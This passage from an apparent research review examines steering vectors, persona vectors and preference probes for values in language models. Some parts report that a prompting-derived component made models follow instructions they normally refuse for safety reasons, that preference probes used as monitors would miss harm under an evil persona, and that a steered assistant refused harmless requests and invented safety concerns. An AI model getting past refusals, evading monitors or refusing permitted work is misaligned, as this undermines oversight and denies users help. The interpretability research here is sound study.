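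The prompted direction's lead almost disappears in the free-form answers, where the unprompted remainder does slightly better than the prompted one. This fits the idea that the prompted direction's advantage has more to do with how the model fills in a questionnaire than with what it values. The results for Llama 3.1 8B fit that idea less well. In its English free-form answers, at the same steering strength, the prompted direction scored 0.88 and the unprompted one 0.63, while the prompted remainder scored 0.35 and the unprompted remainder −0.03.

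The remainders can't safely be read as the "value only" and "obedience only" parts either. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) found that many geometrically different vectors change a model's behaviour in the same way, so successful steering can't show which of them represents a concept. This result comes from two models and five traits.

### Vocabulary and diversity

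For several values, the vocabulary projections of the two directions differ clearly. These are some of the highest-scoring tokens in Qwen2.5-7B:

| Value | Unprompted | Prompted | Unprompted remainder | Prompted remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | target, data, development | success, excellence, goals | features, information, popular | Achievement, accomplishments, milestones |
| Benevolence | kindness, compassionate, social | kindness, compassion, caring | topics, discussing, cultural | caring, compassion, generosity |
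| Conformity | respectful, mutual, avoid | respect, norms, uphold | address, insecure, inappropriate | conformity, harmony, norms |

Directions extracted with a value prompt generally concentrate on a few words closely tied to the value, while those extracted without one spread over more general vocabulary. Benevolence is an exception. "Kindness" is the top word for both of its directions, so leaving out the value prompt doesn't remove the words about kindness.

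The prompted remainders often promote the name of the value, or fragments of it such as "bene" and "hed". The model may partly be copying the name from the system prompt. To test whether this explains the narrow vocabulary, Han and colleagues wrote prompts that described behaviour without naming the value, such as seeking out difficult tasks and setting demanding goals. They measured the breadth of the promoted vocabulary by its normalized entropy, which is higher when the scores are spread over more tokens. The entropy was 0.141 for the original prompts, 0.159 for the new ones and 0.313 without a prompt, so naming the value accounts for only a small part of the difference between prompted and unprompted vocabulary.

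When two directions with cosine $c$ are each orthogonalized against the other, the cosine between the remainders is $-c$, so if $c$ is positive, the remainders point partly away from each other. The vocabulary lists for Conformity show this effect: "conformity", "harmony" and "conform" are among the tokens that the prompted remainder promotes most and the unprompted remainder suppresses most. The unprompted remainder therefore partly suppresses value words, which may be one reason its vocabulary looks so neutral.

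The projections poorly predict which words the model uses. Han and colleagues compared the 50 highest-scoring tokens with the 50 most frequent words in the steered answers. The overlap was 11% for prompted directions and 2.4% for unprompted ones.

Unprompted directions also produced somewhat more varied answers. In answers to dilemmas, the share of distinct two-word sequences was 0.362 with unprompted steering and 0.342 with prompted steering, but a version of this measure that adjusts for length was 0.298 for both. The remainders differed much more in Qwen2.5-7B, where the unprompted one scored 0.402 and the prompted one 0.203. In the two other main models, the prompted remainder scored 0.396 and 0.369, close to its unprompted counterpart. Even without steering, answers were more varied when there was no value prompt, so the directions seem to carry over a difference that already existed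 in the texts.

### Other languages, a game and the value circle

Han and colleagues present three results as evidence that the directions capture the meaning of values and not just incidental features of the texts.

The researchers extracted the directions from English answers, then steered the model while it answered translated questionnaires in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean. In Qwen2.5-7B, both the prompted and unprompted directions raised scores in all four languages. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the unprompted direction lowered scores in all four, including by 1.61 points in Korean. The successful transfer shows that the effect doesn't depend on English words. But about 20% of the top tokens for the prompted remainders are not English, and many of these are translations of value terms, such as the Chinese for "safety" and "respect". A direction could therefore transfer between languages by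 promoting equivalent value terms in each.

The game test comes closer to measuring decisions. MACHIAVELLI is a collection of text adventures in which the player repeatedly chooses what to do, and the scoring counts acts of power-seeking and ethical violations. Han and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B with its directions for Power and Benevolence:

| Direction added | Change in power-seeking | Change in violations |
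|---|---|---|
| Power, prompted | +11.3% | +12.3% |
| Power, unprompted | +6.6% | +9.0% |
| Benevolence, prompted | −3.1% | −7.5% |
| Benevolence, unprompted | −3.2% | −9.8% |

All the changes go in the expected direction. Vocabulary alone can't easily explain them, because the game scores what the player does, but they could still reflect a general good-bad signal or a change of character. The prompted direction has the larger effect for Power but not for Benevolence, so its lead on the questionnaire doesn't carry over consistently to the game. The results cover only two values in one model, without confidence intervals or random directions for comparison.

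For their third result, Han and colleagues reduced the ten shared axes from Qwen2.5-7B to two dimensions, which captured 72.5% of the variance. Related values clustered in roughly the order that Schwartz's circle predicts. The axes for the differences between prompted and unprompted directions showed no such structure, though the paper supports this with a plot rather than a measure of fit.

For the shared axes, they did measure the fit, by rotating and scaling the axes to match the theoretical circle as closely as possible:

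| Model | Four groups of values: shared axes | Random directions | Ten values: shared axes | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.707 | 0.558 | 0.294 | 0.231 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.595 | 0.532 | 0.244 | 0.239 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.643 | 0.532 | 0.254 | 0.247 |

A perfect match would score 1. Random directions score surprisingly well because the procedure has a lot of freedom when it fits so few points. At the level of individual values, only Qwen2.5 7B clearly scores higher than random directions. Vocabulary could also produce a circle, because people discuss Tradition and Conformity in similar terms and Tradition and Stimulation in very different ones. A text embedding of answers about each value might therefore arrange the values similarly, but the study doesn't include this baseline.

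Han and colleagues also looked for neurons that write along the shared axis. Amplifying these neurons raised Qwen2.5-7B's questionnaire score by an average of 1.44 across five languages, compared with 0.39 for neurons unique to the unprompted direction and 0.86 for those unique to the prompted one. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, amplifying any of the three groups lowered the average score. The paper describes many shared neurons as encoding abstract value concepts, but only 5% to 9% of the selected neurons had automatically generated descriptions related to values. The three shared neurons it lists for Achievement respond to items such as proper nouns and percentages.

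### The component that prompting adds

For each value $s$, Han and colleagues subtracted the unprompted direction from the prompted one:

$$\delta_s = v_{s,\text{prompted}} - v_{s,\text{unprompted}}$$

The ten differences had an average pairwise cosine of 0.476, whereas random directions in the residual stream have a cosine close to zero. The differences should have little in common if prompting only strengthened each value separately. If each difference is the sum of a common part and a perpendicular part of its own, with the same lengths for every value, a cosine of 0.476 means that the common part accounts for about 48% of the squared length. A large share of what prompting adds is therefore the same for Benevolence as for Power.

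A comparison with directions for altruism and forgiveness supports the same conclusion. Other researchers extracted these directions from Qwen2.5-7B with persona-style prompts. The unprompted direction for Power has a cosine of 0.03 with altruism and −0.21 with forgiveness, while the prompted one has 0.23 and 0.09. A desire for power should not make anyone more altruistic or forgiving, so the higher cosines probably come from what prompted directions have in common.

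Han and colleagues interpret the common part as compliance with instructions. To test this, they steered models with the average of the ten differences on two tasks unrelated to values. In one, a model translated an English sentence about someone of unclear gender into Spanish or French, with an instruction to refer to the person as a man or a woman. The other was IFEval, a set of instructions that a program can check, such as including a keyword or keeping to a length.

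| Task and model | No steering | Strength 4 | Strength 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Translation, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| IFEval, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.285 | 0.292 | 0.304 |
| IFEval, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.209 | 0.092 | 0.096 |
| IFEval, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.303 | 0.152 | 0.146 |

The component modestly improved translation at the higher strength, but it halved the IFEval scores of two of the three models. Han and colleagues suggest that it makes models more willing to do what they can already do, without adding new abilities. That would explain why the scores didn't improve, but not why they fell so far. The steering itself may have damaged the models' performance. The component also made models more likely to follow instructions they would normally refuse for safety reasons. These results fit a readiness to go along with a request or an assigned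 role better than a general ability to follow instructions precisely.

A model's readiness to comply could easily raise its questionnaire scores. In the Portrait Values Questionnaire, respondents score higher on a value by agreeing that they resemble a person described as holding it. A component that makes the model more agreeable should therefore raise the scores for all ten values, even ones that conflict. This means a direction that raises scores more may contain more obedience and no more of the value. A researcher who compares several extraction methods and keeps the one with the largest gain may be selecting for obedience.

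To check for this, the researcher can record all ten scores while steering towards one value. If a Power direction raises Power by two points and Benevolence by one and a half, most of the gain in Power probably comes from a general tendency to agree. Subtracting the model's average rating over all the items, as psychologists often do with human respondents, removes the part of the gain that all the values share. Steering with the common component alone would show how much it raises the scores without any specific value.

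### Splitting a direction without naming the confound first

Orthogonalization can remove only what a researcher has already thought of. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, break a difference in means into parts first and find out afterwards what each part does:

1. They record the activation at every token of the positive and negative texts. They then pair each positive activation with the most similar negative one in the same batch and subtract. Similar activations often come from similar words, so the subtraction should cancel much of what is specific to the word and keep the difference in context.
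2. They train a small sparse autoencoder on these differences. It has only 16 units, about four of which are active at a time.
3. They steer the model with each of the 16 directions. An LLM judge compares the steered answers with ordinary ones and describes what changed.
4. Other LLM judges discard directions that are irrelevant, redundant or don't have the described effect.

The researchers tested the method on two layers each of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. In one dataset, the positive texts were answers to biomedical questions and the negative texts were answers to general ones. The parts that remained in a late layer of Llama included clinical treatment terms, frequent references to research studies, immunology terms and "Frequent use of the word 'patients'". The last is a purely lexical cue, which the method found without anyone suspecting it beforehand. In the second dataset, which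 contrasted unsafe with safe answers, the difference in means included a part that worked against the behaviour the researchers had extracted it for.

Hiramatsu and colleagues measured how consistent a direction's effect was by having a judge describe the most noticeable change in each of 128 steered answers, then computing the average similarity of the descriptions. On the biomedical data, the average similarity was 0.14 to 0.21 for the difference in means and 0.33 to 0.46 for the parts. The parts were also more consistent in three of the four settings with the other dataset.

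The filtering accounts for some of this improvement. When the researchers applied the same filter to randomly chosen differences instead of the autoencoder's directions, those that passed still usually beat the difference in means. But only 13 of 128 random differences passed, compared with 36 of the autoencoder's 128 directions. Singular value decomposition did about as well on consistency but found different concepts.

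The decomposition also isn't unique. Retraining the autoencoder from a different random start gave broadly similar but not identical parts, and using more units gave finer distinctions. The filter removes most of the directions, so much of the original difference remains unnamed. LLM judges chose the names, and there were no human labels to check them against.

A researcher who applied the method to benevolent and selfish answers might get separate parts for the word "kind", a gentle tone and attention to other people's needs. Consistency wouldn't show which part represents the value, since a direction that inserts "kind" into every answer is also consistent. The researcher would still have to test how each part affects the model's choices.

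The method can't separate things that always occur together in its training data. If every benevolent answer is also warm, the autoencoder can reconstruct the differences most efficiently with a single unit for both, and the judge may well label that unit "kindness". Training the autoencoder on texts like those about the generator, where half of the benevolent decisions come without kind words, would encourage it to use separate units for benevolence and warmth.

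## Changing the persona while the options stay the same

If every benevolent text in a dataset has a kind speaker, splitting the direction derived from that dataset can't separate kind values from a kind character. Researchers can separate them by changing the character while keeping the options the same, because only a direction that rates the options should then rank them in a different order.

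### Persona vectors

Most research on characters inside language models uses persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in *Persona Vectors* (2025). A persona vector is a difference in means for a character trait. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual recipe, which uses five pairs of opposite system prompts and 20 questions. Sun and Zhang used a version of this recipe to find their altruism direction.

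Chen and colleagues extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy (flattering the user), hallucination (making up facts) and four milder traits such as humour. Researchers now use such vectors to steer models, monitor how fine-tuning changes them and filter training data.

The recipe uses an LLM judge twice, as Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) explain in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*. The judge first filters the answers so that only coherent ones that show the intended trait go into the average, and then scores the steered answers to show whether the vector works. If the judge mistakes a gentle tone for a kind decision, the vector will contain the tone, and steered answers with that tone will score as successes. Izawa and colleagues compared GPT-4.1-mini's trait scores with the judgments of three people, who agreed with it on 92.8% of pairs. But each pair combined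 an answer scored above 80 with one scored between 10 and 30, and the people read the same prose as the judge. The check therefore shows that the scores are not arbitrary, but it can't show whether they reflect tone or decisions.

There is good evidence that these vectors represent whole characters. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) review experiments in which fine-tuning on a narrow task changes a model's behaviour well beyond that task. In one, researchers trained a model to answer a coding question with a command that deletes files, and it then named Hitler as a dinner guest. The training had shifted the model along a direction for an evil character, which also brought out the character's other traits.

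Moskvoretskii and colleagues traced persona vectors through the training of OLMo-3 7B. Early in training a model can't follow system prompts, so they described a character ("Alex operates with intent to cause harm") and had the model continue the story. They could extract working vectors after 0.22% of pretraining, long before assistant training began. Vectors from these early snapshots still steered the finished assistant, although the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final vectors. A persona vector can therefore come from what the model learned about characters in text rather than from the assistant's own values.

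The recipe also works poorly for values that a model already shows. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) tested 53 traits in two open models. All nine traits related to carrying out tasks, including "ethical", were strongly present without steering, and steering raised them by at most ten points out of 100. One model, gpt-oss-20b, refused to write any examples when the system prompt mentioned evil, so the recipe produced no evil vector, though one taken from a fine-tuned version of the model did work. A weak effect from adding a "benevolence" vector to a benevolent assistant is therefore hard to interpret, and subtracting the vector would be a better test.

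### The same three heads for evil and for humour

Izawa and colleagues wanted to know which components produce persona vectors. They studied evil, sycophancy, hallucination, humour, passion and "loser", a defeatist character. In Qwen2.5-7B, the persona direction in the residual stream changed sharply after the attention block of layer 20 and stayed nearly constant from there on. They then computed a difference in means $v_i$ for what each head in that block adds to the stream, and scored the head by its contribution to the block's total:

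$$s_i = v_i^\top v_{\text{attn}}, \qquad v_{\text{attn}} = \sum_i v_i$$

The scores add up to the squared length of $v_{\text{attn}}$, so each score is one head's share of that total. Heads 3, 5 and 28 had the highest scores for all six traits. In Llama 3.1 8B, three heads in layer 14 had the highest scores for all six. Izawa and colleagues call these style modulation heads. Steering any one of them raised the trait scores, though the most effective head differed from trait to trait.

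In the ablation test, Izawa and colleagues prompted Qwen to show each trait while they set the high-scoring heads to zero, first in layer 20 and then also in layers 15 and 19. Trait scores fell sharply. Removing random heads had no such effect, and neither did removing high-scoring heads in layers 24 and 18, where steering had done little. The answers stayed coherent, and scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, held steady. Scores on IFEval, a test of instruction following, also held steady after the heads in layers 20 and 15 were removed, but the researchers don't claim this for layer 19.

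The heads may control style, as their name suggests, and produce humour and malice in the same way as formality. They may instead move the model out of its default character and into another, or carry the system prompt's description of a role forward to the answer. Either would give the same results, because each of the six traits is also a character and the opposite prompt always describes a helpful assistant. IFEval doesn't rule out the last possibility, because following a rule about length or keywords differs from adopting a role.

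Characters whose manner and values vary separately could distinguish style from character:

| | Warm manner | Curt manner |
|---|---|---|
| Generous | A nurse who comforts everyone and gives away her savings | A gruff mechanic who fixes his neighbours' cars for free and hates being thanked |
| Selfish | A charming salesman who flatters his customers and overcharges them | A rude landlord who keeps every deposit |

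If the heads handle style, ablating them should make the nurse and the mechanic sound alike but leave both generous. If they handle character, the nurse and the salesman should also give more similar amounts. To test whether the heads merely relay the system prompt, a researcher could repeat the ablation without one, on characters trained into the weights.

Izawa and colleagues themselves doubt that style is the full explanation. When they steered the heads towards evil, sycophancy or hallucination, scores for knowledge and instruction-following sometimes fell further than when they steered the residual stream. They conclude that harmful responses "are not just stylistic artifacts" and partly share circuits with factual reasoning and instruction-following. This evidence is indirect, because a loss of accuracy shows that the intervention affected something besides style, but not necessarily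 a value. A model steered to make up facts should also do worse on a knowledge test anyway.

For localization claims, the overlap between traits matters more than the name. A researcher who had studied only evil could have reported that Qwen encodes malice in three heads of layer 20, and the ablation would have supported the claim. But the same three heads matter just as much for jokes, so if malice has its own representation here, it must be in what the heads write. The small number of heads may not generalize either, because Izawa and colleagues found such heads in several layers of two larger models.

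### A preference probe that follows the character

All of these studies score prose. Gilg and colleagues started from revealed preferences, which are preferences inferred from what a model picks and not from what it says. They showed Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B two tasks at a time and let the model choose which to complete. The 6,000 tasks included competition mathematics, everyday requests and requests for help with crimes. From the choices they estimated a utility $\mu$ for each task, using a standard model of noisy choice:

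$$P(\text{choose } i \text{ over } j) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i - \mu_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma$ measures how much a task's appeal varies from one choice to the next. A linear probe then learned to predict each task's $\mu$ from the residual stream at the end of a prompt containing only that task.

On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. On topics that the probe hadn't trained on, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87. The text-only baseline was a probe trained on the same utilities, but with embeddings from Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a recent and capable text encoder. It did worse for both models, and by a larger margin on new topics.

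For the persona test, Gilg and colleagues took 500 harmful requests and paired each with a harmless request on the same topic. They inserted a response that fulfilled the request as the model's own turn and read the probe at the end of that response. They did this once with the default assistant and once with a prompt that gave Gemma the persona of a sadist named Damien Kross. The table gives the average score of the harmful version minus that of the harmless one.

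| | Default assistant | Evil persona | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on Gemma | −4.52 | +1.15 | +5.67 |
| Text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 | +2.22 |

Each figure is the difference between two responses under the same persona. A direction that only encoded whether the speaker is evil would add the same amount to both responses, leaving the difference unchanged. The sign change is therefore evidence against a pure persona direction. It is also evidence against a fixed harmfulness detector, because the difference would then have kept the same sign.

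However, the encoder's gap also shrank by more than two thirds, so the wording of the conversation explains much of the narrowing, though not the reversal. The encoder is a serious baseline because its scores for true and false statements did reverse when a prompt included an instruction to lie.

Not every persona prompt reverses the scores. Gilg and colleagues also tried "Aura", a persona that believes it has subjective experience and prefers tasks that involve reflection. Aura doesn't favour harm, and its prompt narrowed the gap without changing its sign.

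Smaller changes in preference moved the readout too. After prompts such as "You adore cheese", changes in the probe's scores for tasks about cheese correlated at about 0.95 with changes in the model's choices. In another test, the researchers gave Gemma a ten-sentence biography and changed only the last sentence, from "You are fascinated by TED talks on AI" to one that describes the talks as painfully dull. In 36 of 40 such comparisons, the task that matched the changed sentence shifted most out of 50 tasks.

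#### Steering and transfer between personas

To test whether the direction affects choices, Gilg and colleagues added it to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from the tokens of the other at layer 23. As they raised the strength from −0.06 to +0.06 times the stream's average length, the chance that Gemma chose the task it was added to rose from about 0.01 to about 0.99. A random direction had no effect. They ran every pair in both orders, so a preference for the first option can't explain the result. They chose the range after seeing the data, and 38 of the 150 test pairs contained a task they had already used to pick the layer, but neither problem could plausibly produce an effect of this size.

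When both tasks were harmless, steering only one of them upward hardly raised its chance of being chosen under the default assistant, perhaps because that persona already rates ordinary tasks highly. Under the evil persona, the same steering raised that chance above 0.7.

The researchers then fitted separate utilities for six personas: Aura, a mathematician, a power-seeking strategist, a contrarian, a slacker and the sadist. The probe predicted each persona's utilities better than the assistant's own utilities did, which it should not do if it could read only the assistant's preferences. The sadist's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's, but +0.24 with the probe's predictions from the sadist's activations. Steering with the assistant's direction moved the choices of every persona, from about 0.05 to 0.95 on average.

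A correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variance in the sadist's preferences, so the transfer is real but weak in the most interesting case. Across pairs of the six personas, a probe's predictions had an average correlation of 0.43 with the utilities of the persona it was applied to and 0.67 with those of the persona it was trained on, so much of what a probe learns evidently stays tied to its training persona. With the number of tasks fixed at 2,000, average transfer rose from 0.49 with one training persona to 0.71 with four.

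On Gemma, then, the direction meets all three conditions for a value representation. It predicts choices, shifts when valuations shift and changes choices under steering. It doesn't meet the further condition for representing one particular value, because the same probe also separates true statements from false ones by 1.9 standard deviations, and it was trained on tasks that differ in topic, difficulty and morality at once. It behaves like a general good-bad signal whose content depends on the character. Steering on open-ended questions fits this description, since it raised an LLM judge's evil score for the sadist's answers from 3.1 to 4.9 but left the default assistant's score at the bottom of the scale.

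### Preference or compliance with the persona prompt

Gilg and colleagues gather several kinds of evidence against the explanation that the probe measures compliance with the prompt. A direction that measured compliance would also reverse, because under an evil prompt the harmful response is the compliant one.

The steering results are the strongest evidence. If the direction encoded compliance with the persona prompt, adding it should push the sadist towards the harmful task whichever task the researchers steered. Instead, the sadist chose the harmless task when they added the direction to that one. Moving the persona prompt to an earlier turn, away from the tasks, changed little. The chance of choosing the steered task still ranged from 0.10 to 0.90, compared with 0.06 to 0.94 before.

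Other tests use prompts that give the model conflicting preferences about a task without specifying which should win, so there is no single answer to comply with. For example, one prompt tells the model that it loves cheese and finds maths tedious, and the task is a maths problem about cheese. In these tests, shifts in the readout still had a correlation of 0.88 with shifts in choice.

The model also had no persona prompt to comply with when the probe was trained. Nor did the versions of Llama 3.1 8B that other researchers had fine-tuned to have characters such as sarcastic or loving. A probe from the ordinary model predicted the preferences of all eleven characters better than the ordinary model's utilities did. Finally, steering the default assistant strongly in either direction made it uncooperative. It refused harmless requests and invented safety concerns when steered down, and rejected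 work as beneath it when steered up.

Together these results make compliance with the persona prompt an unlikely explanation, but the direction might instead mark a task as the one to carry out. Such a direction would also make the model choose whichever task received it, and Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that they can't exclude every account based on instruction-following or salience. Asking the model which of two tasks it would rather avoid would help distinguish these explanations. If the direction marks salience, the model should still name the steered task, whereas if it signals value, the model should name the other one.

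### Where the preference result does not hold

Under the evil persona, the gap clearly reversed only at the end of the response in Gemma. It narrowed towards zero without changing sign at the end of the user's request in Gemma and at both positions in Qwen. At the end of the request, the text encoder separated harmful from harmless tasks better than the probe did.

Steering had little effect on Qwen. Qwen's probe predicted utilities better than Gemma's, but steering with it at a strength of 0.05 changed the chance of choosing a task by only 0.06, compared with 0.94 on Gemma. Even at strengths up to 40 times as large, the change never exceeded 0.17. The experiment was a pilot with ten pairs of tasks. Qwen 3.5 122B also sends each token through only some of its parameters, and models of this design tend to respond weakly to a single steering direction. So far, the evidence on Qwen covers prediction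 and shifting valuations but not causation.

Probes failed to transfer between Qwen's original assistant and a sadistic character that Gilg and colleagues trained into its weights. The fine-tuned model picked the harmful task 78% of the time. The assistant's probe had a correlation of −0.10 with the sadist's utilities, and the sadist's probe had a correlation of 0.05 with the assistant's, although each probe worked well on its own character. This may mean that fine-tuning creates new preference mechanisms, while a prompt reuses the existing ones. But the successful transfers between prompted personas all come from Gemma, so the failure could also be specific to Qwen. The fine-tuned Llama characters also show that training a character into the weights doesn't always prevent transfer.

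A persona prompt may also not fully replace the assistant. In one transcript, Gemma was given the sadist prompt and asked what makes a meaningful life. It replied that it was a harmless AI assistant and would not play the role, and it took on the sadist persona only under steering. If the assistant's preferences remain partly active under a persona prompt, that could explain why the gap reversed only to +1.15. It would also make transfer from the assistant easier than if the persona had fully replaced it.

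The direction is also not unique. When Gilg and colleagues removed it from Gemma's recorded activations and trained a new probe on what remained, the new probe predicted utilities on familiar topics almost as well. They could repeat this several times. Only the first direction generalized well to new topics, but the second tracked the preferences of different personas nearly as closely, with a median correlation of 0.55 compared with 0.58 for the first.

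Removing the first direction while Gemma was choosing left 98% to 99% of its choices unchanged. Oddly, removing a random direction changed more of them, leaving 75% to 97% the same. The researchers favor the explanation that the computation is spread over many directions, so the model can do without this one. The direction is a powerful way to steer Gemma, but the study doesn't show that Gemma depends on it when nobody is steering.

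### Whose values these are

If the readout of an option depends on the character, a sentence such as "Gemma values honesty" is incomplete because it doesn't say which character holds the value. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that later training elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, a chatbot user is talking to something like a character in a story that the model generates, and the values researchers find belong to that character. The early persona vectors in OLMo-3 fit the claim that models learn characters during pretraining.

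Gilg and colleagues used their probes' errors to test the rival view that one underlying agent, with its own preferences, plays every persona. If that agent were the assistant, a probe trained on one character and applied to another should err towards the assistant's preferences. After controlling for the second character's preferences, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.67 with the preferences of the character it was trained on and 0.29 with the assistant's. The errors resembled the mathematician's preferences slightly more than the assistant's, so the assistant had no special influence. This is evidence against the assistant underlying every persona. It is only weak evidence against an agent whose preferences resemble none of the seven characters in the study, because probes trained on those characters' choices would not be expected to detect it.

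Beckmann and Butlin, who are also co-authors of the preference study, ask which entity would have the values if any does. They take three answers seriously:

- The virtual instance is the model as it runs in one conversation. If the character changes halfway, one subject has changed its personality, as people do after some brain injuries.
- The instance-persona is the part of a conversation during which one character is active. The same change then replaces one subject with another.
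- The model-persona is the set of mechanisms that produce a given character wherever it appears, so the same subject turns up in many conversations.

The main argument for the two persona views is that only the separate characters have coherent values, since a conversation can begin with a helpful assistant and end with a character who wants the opposite. The main argument for the virtual instance is that a new character keeps full access to everything the model has stored about the conversation, so it would start out connected to the previous character's thoughts. Beckmann and Butlin don't choose between the three views.

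Testing a localization claim doesn't require settling this, but two of their small experiments affect how to run the test. Both used Qwen 3 32B and a conversation that gradually turns the assistant into an Aura-like character. They tracked the model's position along an axis from the ordinary assistant to other characters. In the first experiment, they held the model near the assistant end whenever it was writing. This barely changed the readout while the model was processing the user's messages. They suggest that the axis describes the user during those turns. If so, a readout averaged over the whole conversation would mix the assistant's position with the user's.

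In the second experiment, they edited only the information that the attention heads had stored at the assistant's earlier tokens, shifting it by about 15% along the axis. When asked "who are you?" ten times, the unedited model always called itself a ghost in the machine, and the edited model always called itself a language model. Part of the character is evidently stored at earlier turns, where a probe on the current token can't detect it. Both results are preliminary and concern one model.

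### Directions that change meaning during a conversation

A persona can also change without anyone writing a persona prompt. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained probes on Gemma 3 27B to tell factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions. They balanced the questions so that "yes" was right as often as "no", and read the stream at the answer itself. They then tracked how well the probe separated the two answers as a conversation went on:

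$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^{+}) - \phi(q_i, a_i^{-})\right]$$

Here $\phi$ is the probe's score, $a_i^{+}$ is the factual answer to question $q_i$, and $a_i^{-}$ is the other answer. A negative margin means the probe scores the other answer above the factual one.

The first test was a short exchange in which the user declares that it is opposite day and the model gives two false answers. The margin turned negative, and a probe for ethical and unethical answers reversed in the same way. Both probes had presumably learned which answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true or the ethical one.

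Lampinen and colleagues then added opposite-day examples to the factuality probe's training data, so that it had to work whether or not the model was playing the game. The probe still failed in longer conversations, including one in which the model discusses its own consciousness and another in which it talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. By the end, the probe scored false answers about the conversation's topic above true ones, though it still scored true answers to general science questions higher. The model's own accuracy on the chakra questions also fell from 78% to zero, while its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95%.

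The role the model plays seems to matter more than the content. The researchers replayed these conversations as if Gemma had written them, but a conversation it did write gave similar results. When the script was an argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the readout swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Science-fiction stories that the user had openly asked for had much less effect. The study covers only a few conversations and doesn't identify the mechanism behind the change.

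If a researcher claims that a direction encodes which answers are true, or which acts are ethical, a reversal in mid-conversation shows that the claim holds only in some contexts. The same reversal is expected if the direction encodes what the current character would assert or favour, in which case the direction's meaning may not have changed. Beckmann and Butlin interpret the factuality result this way. The evidence for ethics is thinner, because Lampinen and colleagues report the reversal only for opposite day and only for a probe trained without the extra examples.

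The difference matters for monitoring models. Under the sadist prompt, Gemma's preference probe gave harmful responses the higher score. An alarm triggered by low scores would therefore fail to go off when the model, playing a malicious character, was about to do something harmful.

The effect of steering can also reverse. Lampinen and colleagues fitted a second direction at the token before the answer. Adding it pushed Gemma towards "yes" when there was no earlier conversation, but towards "no" after the chakra conversation. After the conversation about consciousness, it pushed towards "yes" again, so success in one long conversation doesn't guarantee success in another. Before relying on the sign of a steering effect measured on isolated prompts, a researcher would need to measure it again in the conversations and characters where the model will make its choices.

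## Intervening on the direction and measuring the choice, not the prose

A steering experiment is easiest to interpret when the model's decision is something anyone can read directly, such as an amount of money, a chosen option or a move in a game. An LLM judge's rating also reflects how the answer sounds, and steering changes that too. *When Steering Shifts Discourse* (2026) documents changes in emotional tone, depth of reasoning and self-reference, including in answers to a question that offers only two options.

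The Dictator Game needs no judge at all. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, told Llama 3.1 8B to divide $100 with an anonymous player and to output only an integer. They didn't sample an answer. They took the ten most likely next tokens, kept the ones that were valid amounts, and computed the average gift from their probabilities:

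$$\bar x = \frac{\sum_x x\,P(x)}{\sum_x P(x)}$$

This measure registers shifts too small to change the most likely answer. The model also writes nothing before the number, so steering can't work by changing the prose first. When a model explains itself before deciding, steering may change the explanation, which may then change the choice. Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, steered small models towards emotions such as anger and joy during economic games. In 18 of 23 models, decisions shifted more when the model reasoned step by step. Asking for the decision both alone and after an explanation would show how much of an effect depends on the prose.

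The wording should have its own score, either from word counts or from a judge who reads the explanation with the decision removed.

The amount of money a model gives can reflect more than generosity. In the Dictator Game, a gift brings the giver nothing back. In the Ultimatum Game, the other player can reject the split, leaving both with nothing, and in the Trust Game, the other player receives three times the amount sent and may return some of it. A larger transfer in these two games may therefore reflect fear of rejection or optimism about the other player. Sun and Zhang extracted a separate vector for expecting altruism from others, and it changed the model's predictions about other players more than the altruism vector did. Asking the model to predict the other player's move under the same steering helps separate generosity from optimism.

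### Both signs, several strengths and random directions

If a direction encodes a value, adding it and subtracting it should have opposite effects. But any large enough addition takes the activations outside their usual range, and this can change a choice too. Let $\Delta(\alpha)$ be the change in the choice at steering strength $\alpha$. Running both signs splits the change into two parts:

$$\text{directional} = \frac{\Delta(\alpha)-\Delta(-\alpha)}{2}, \qquad \text{common} = \frac{\Delta(\alpha)+\Delta(-\alpha)}{2}$$

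The part of the effect that is the same whether a direction is added or subtracted includes general disruption. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) found that some concept directions shifted a choice the same way in both cases, while the effect of a direction for valence (how good or bad something feels) depended most clearly on whether it was added or subtracted.

Floor and ceiling effects also end up in the common part. Llama gave away 46.4% of its money without steering and 49.1% when the prompt described it as generous, so a generosity direction has little room to raise the gift. It has much more room to lower the gift, which fell to 22.1% when the prompt described the model as selfish. The Qwen model that Sun and Zhang studied gave only $15 of $100 at baseline, so steering upward is a more informative test for that model.

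The researcher needs to test the intervention at several strengths, because a single large one may only work by damaging the model. At each strength, the researcher should check that the model still gives valid answers, writes coherently and can do simple unrelated tasks, and should base claims on the strengths that pass. Ideally, the researcher should choose those strengths using separate items, before looking at the main results.

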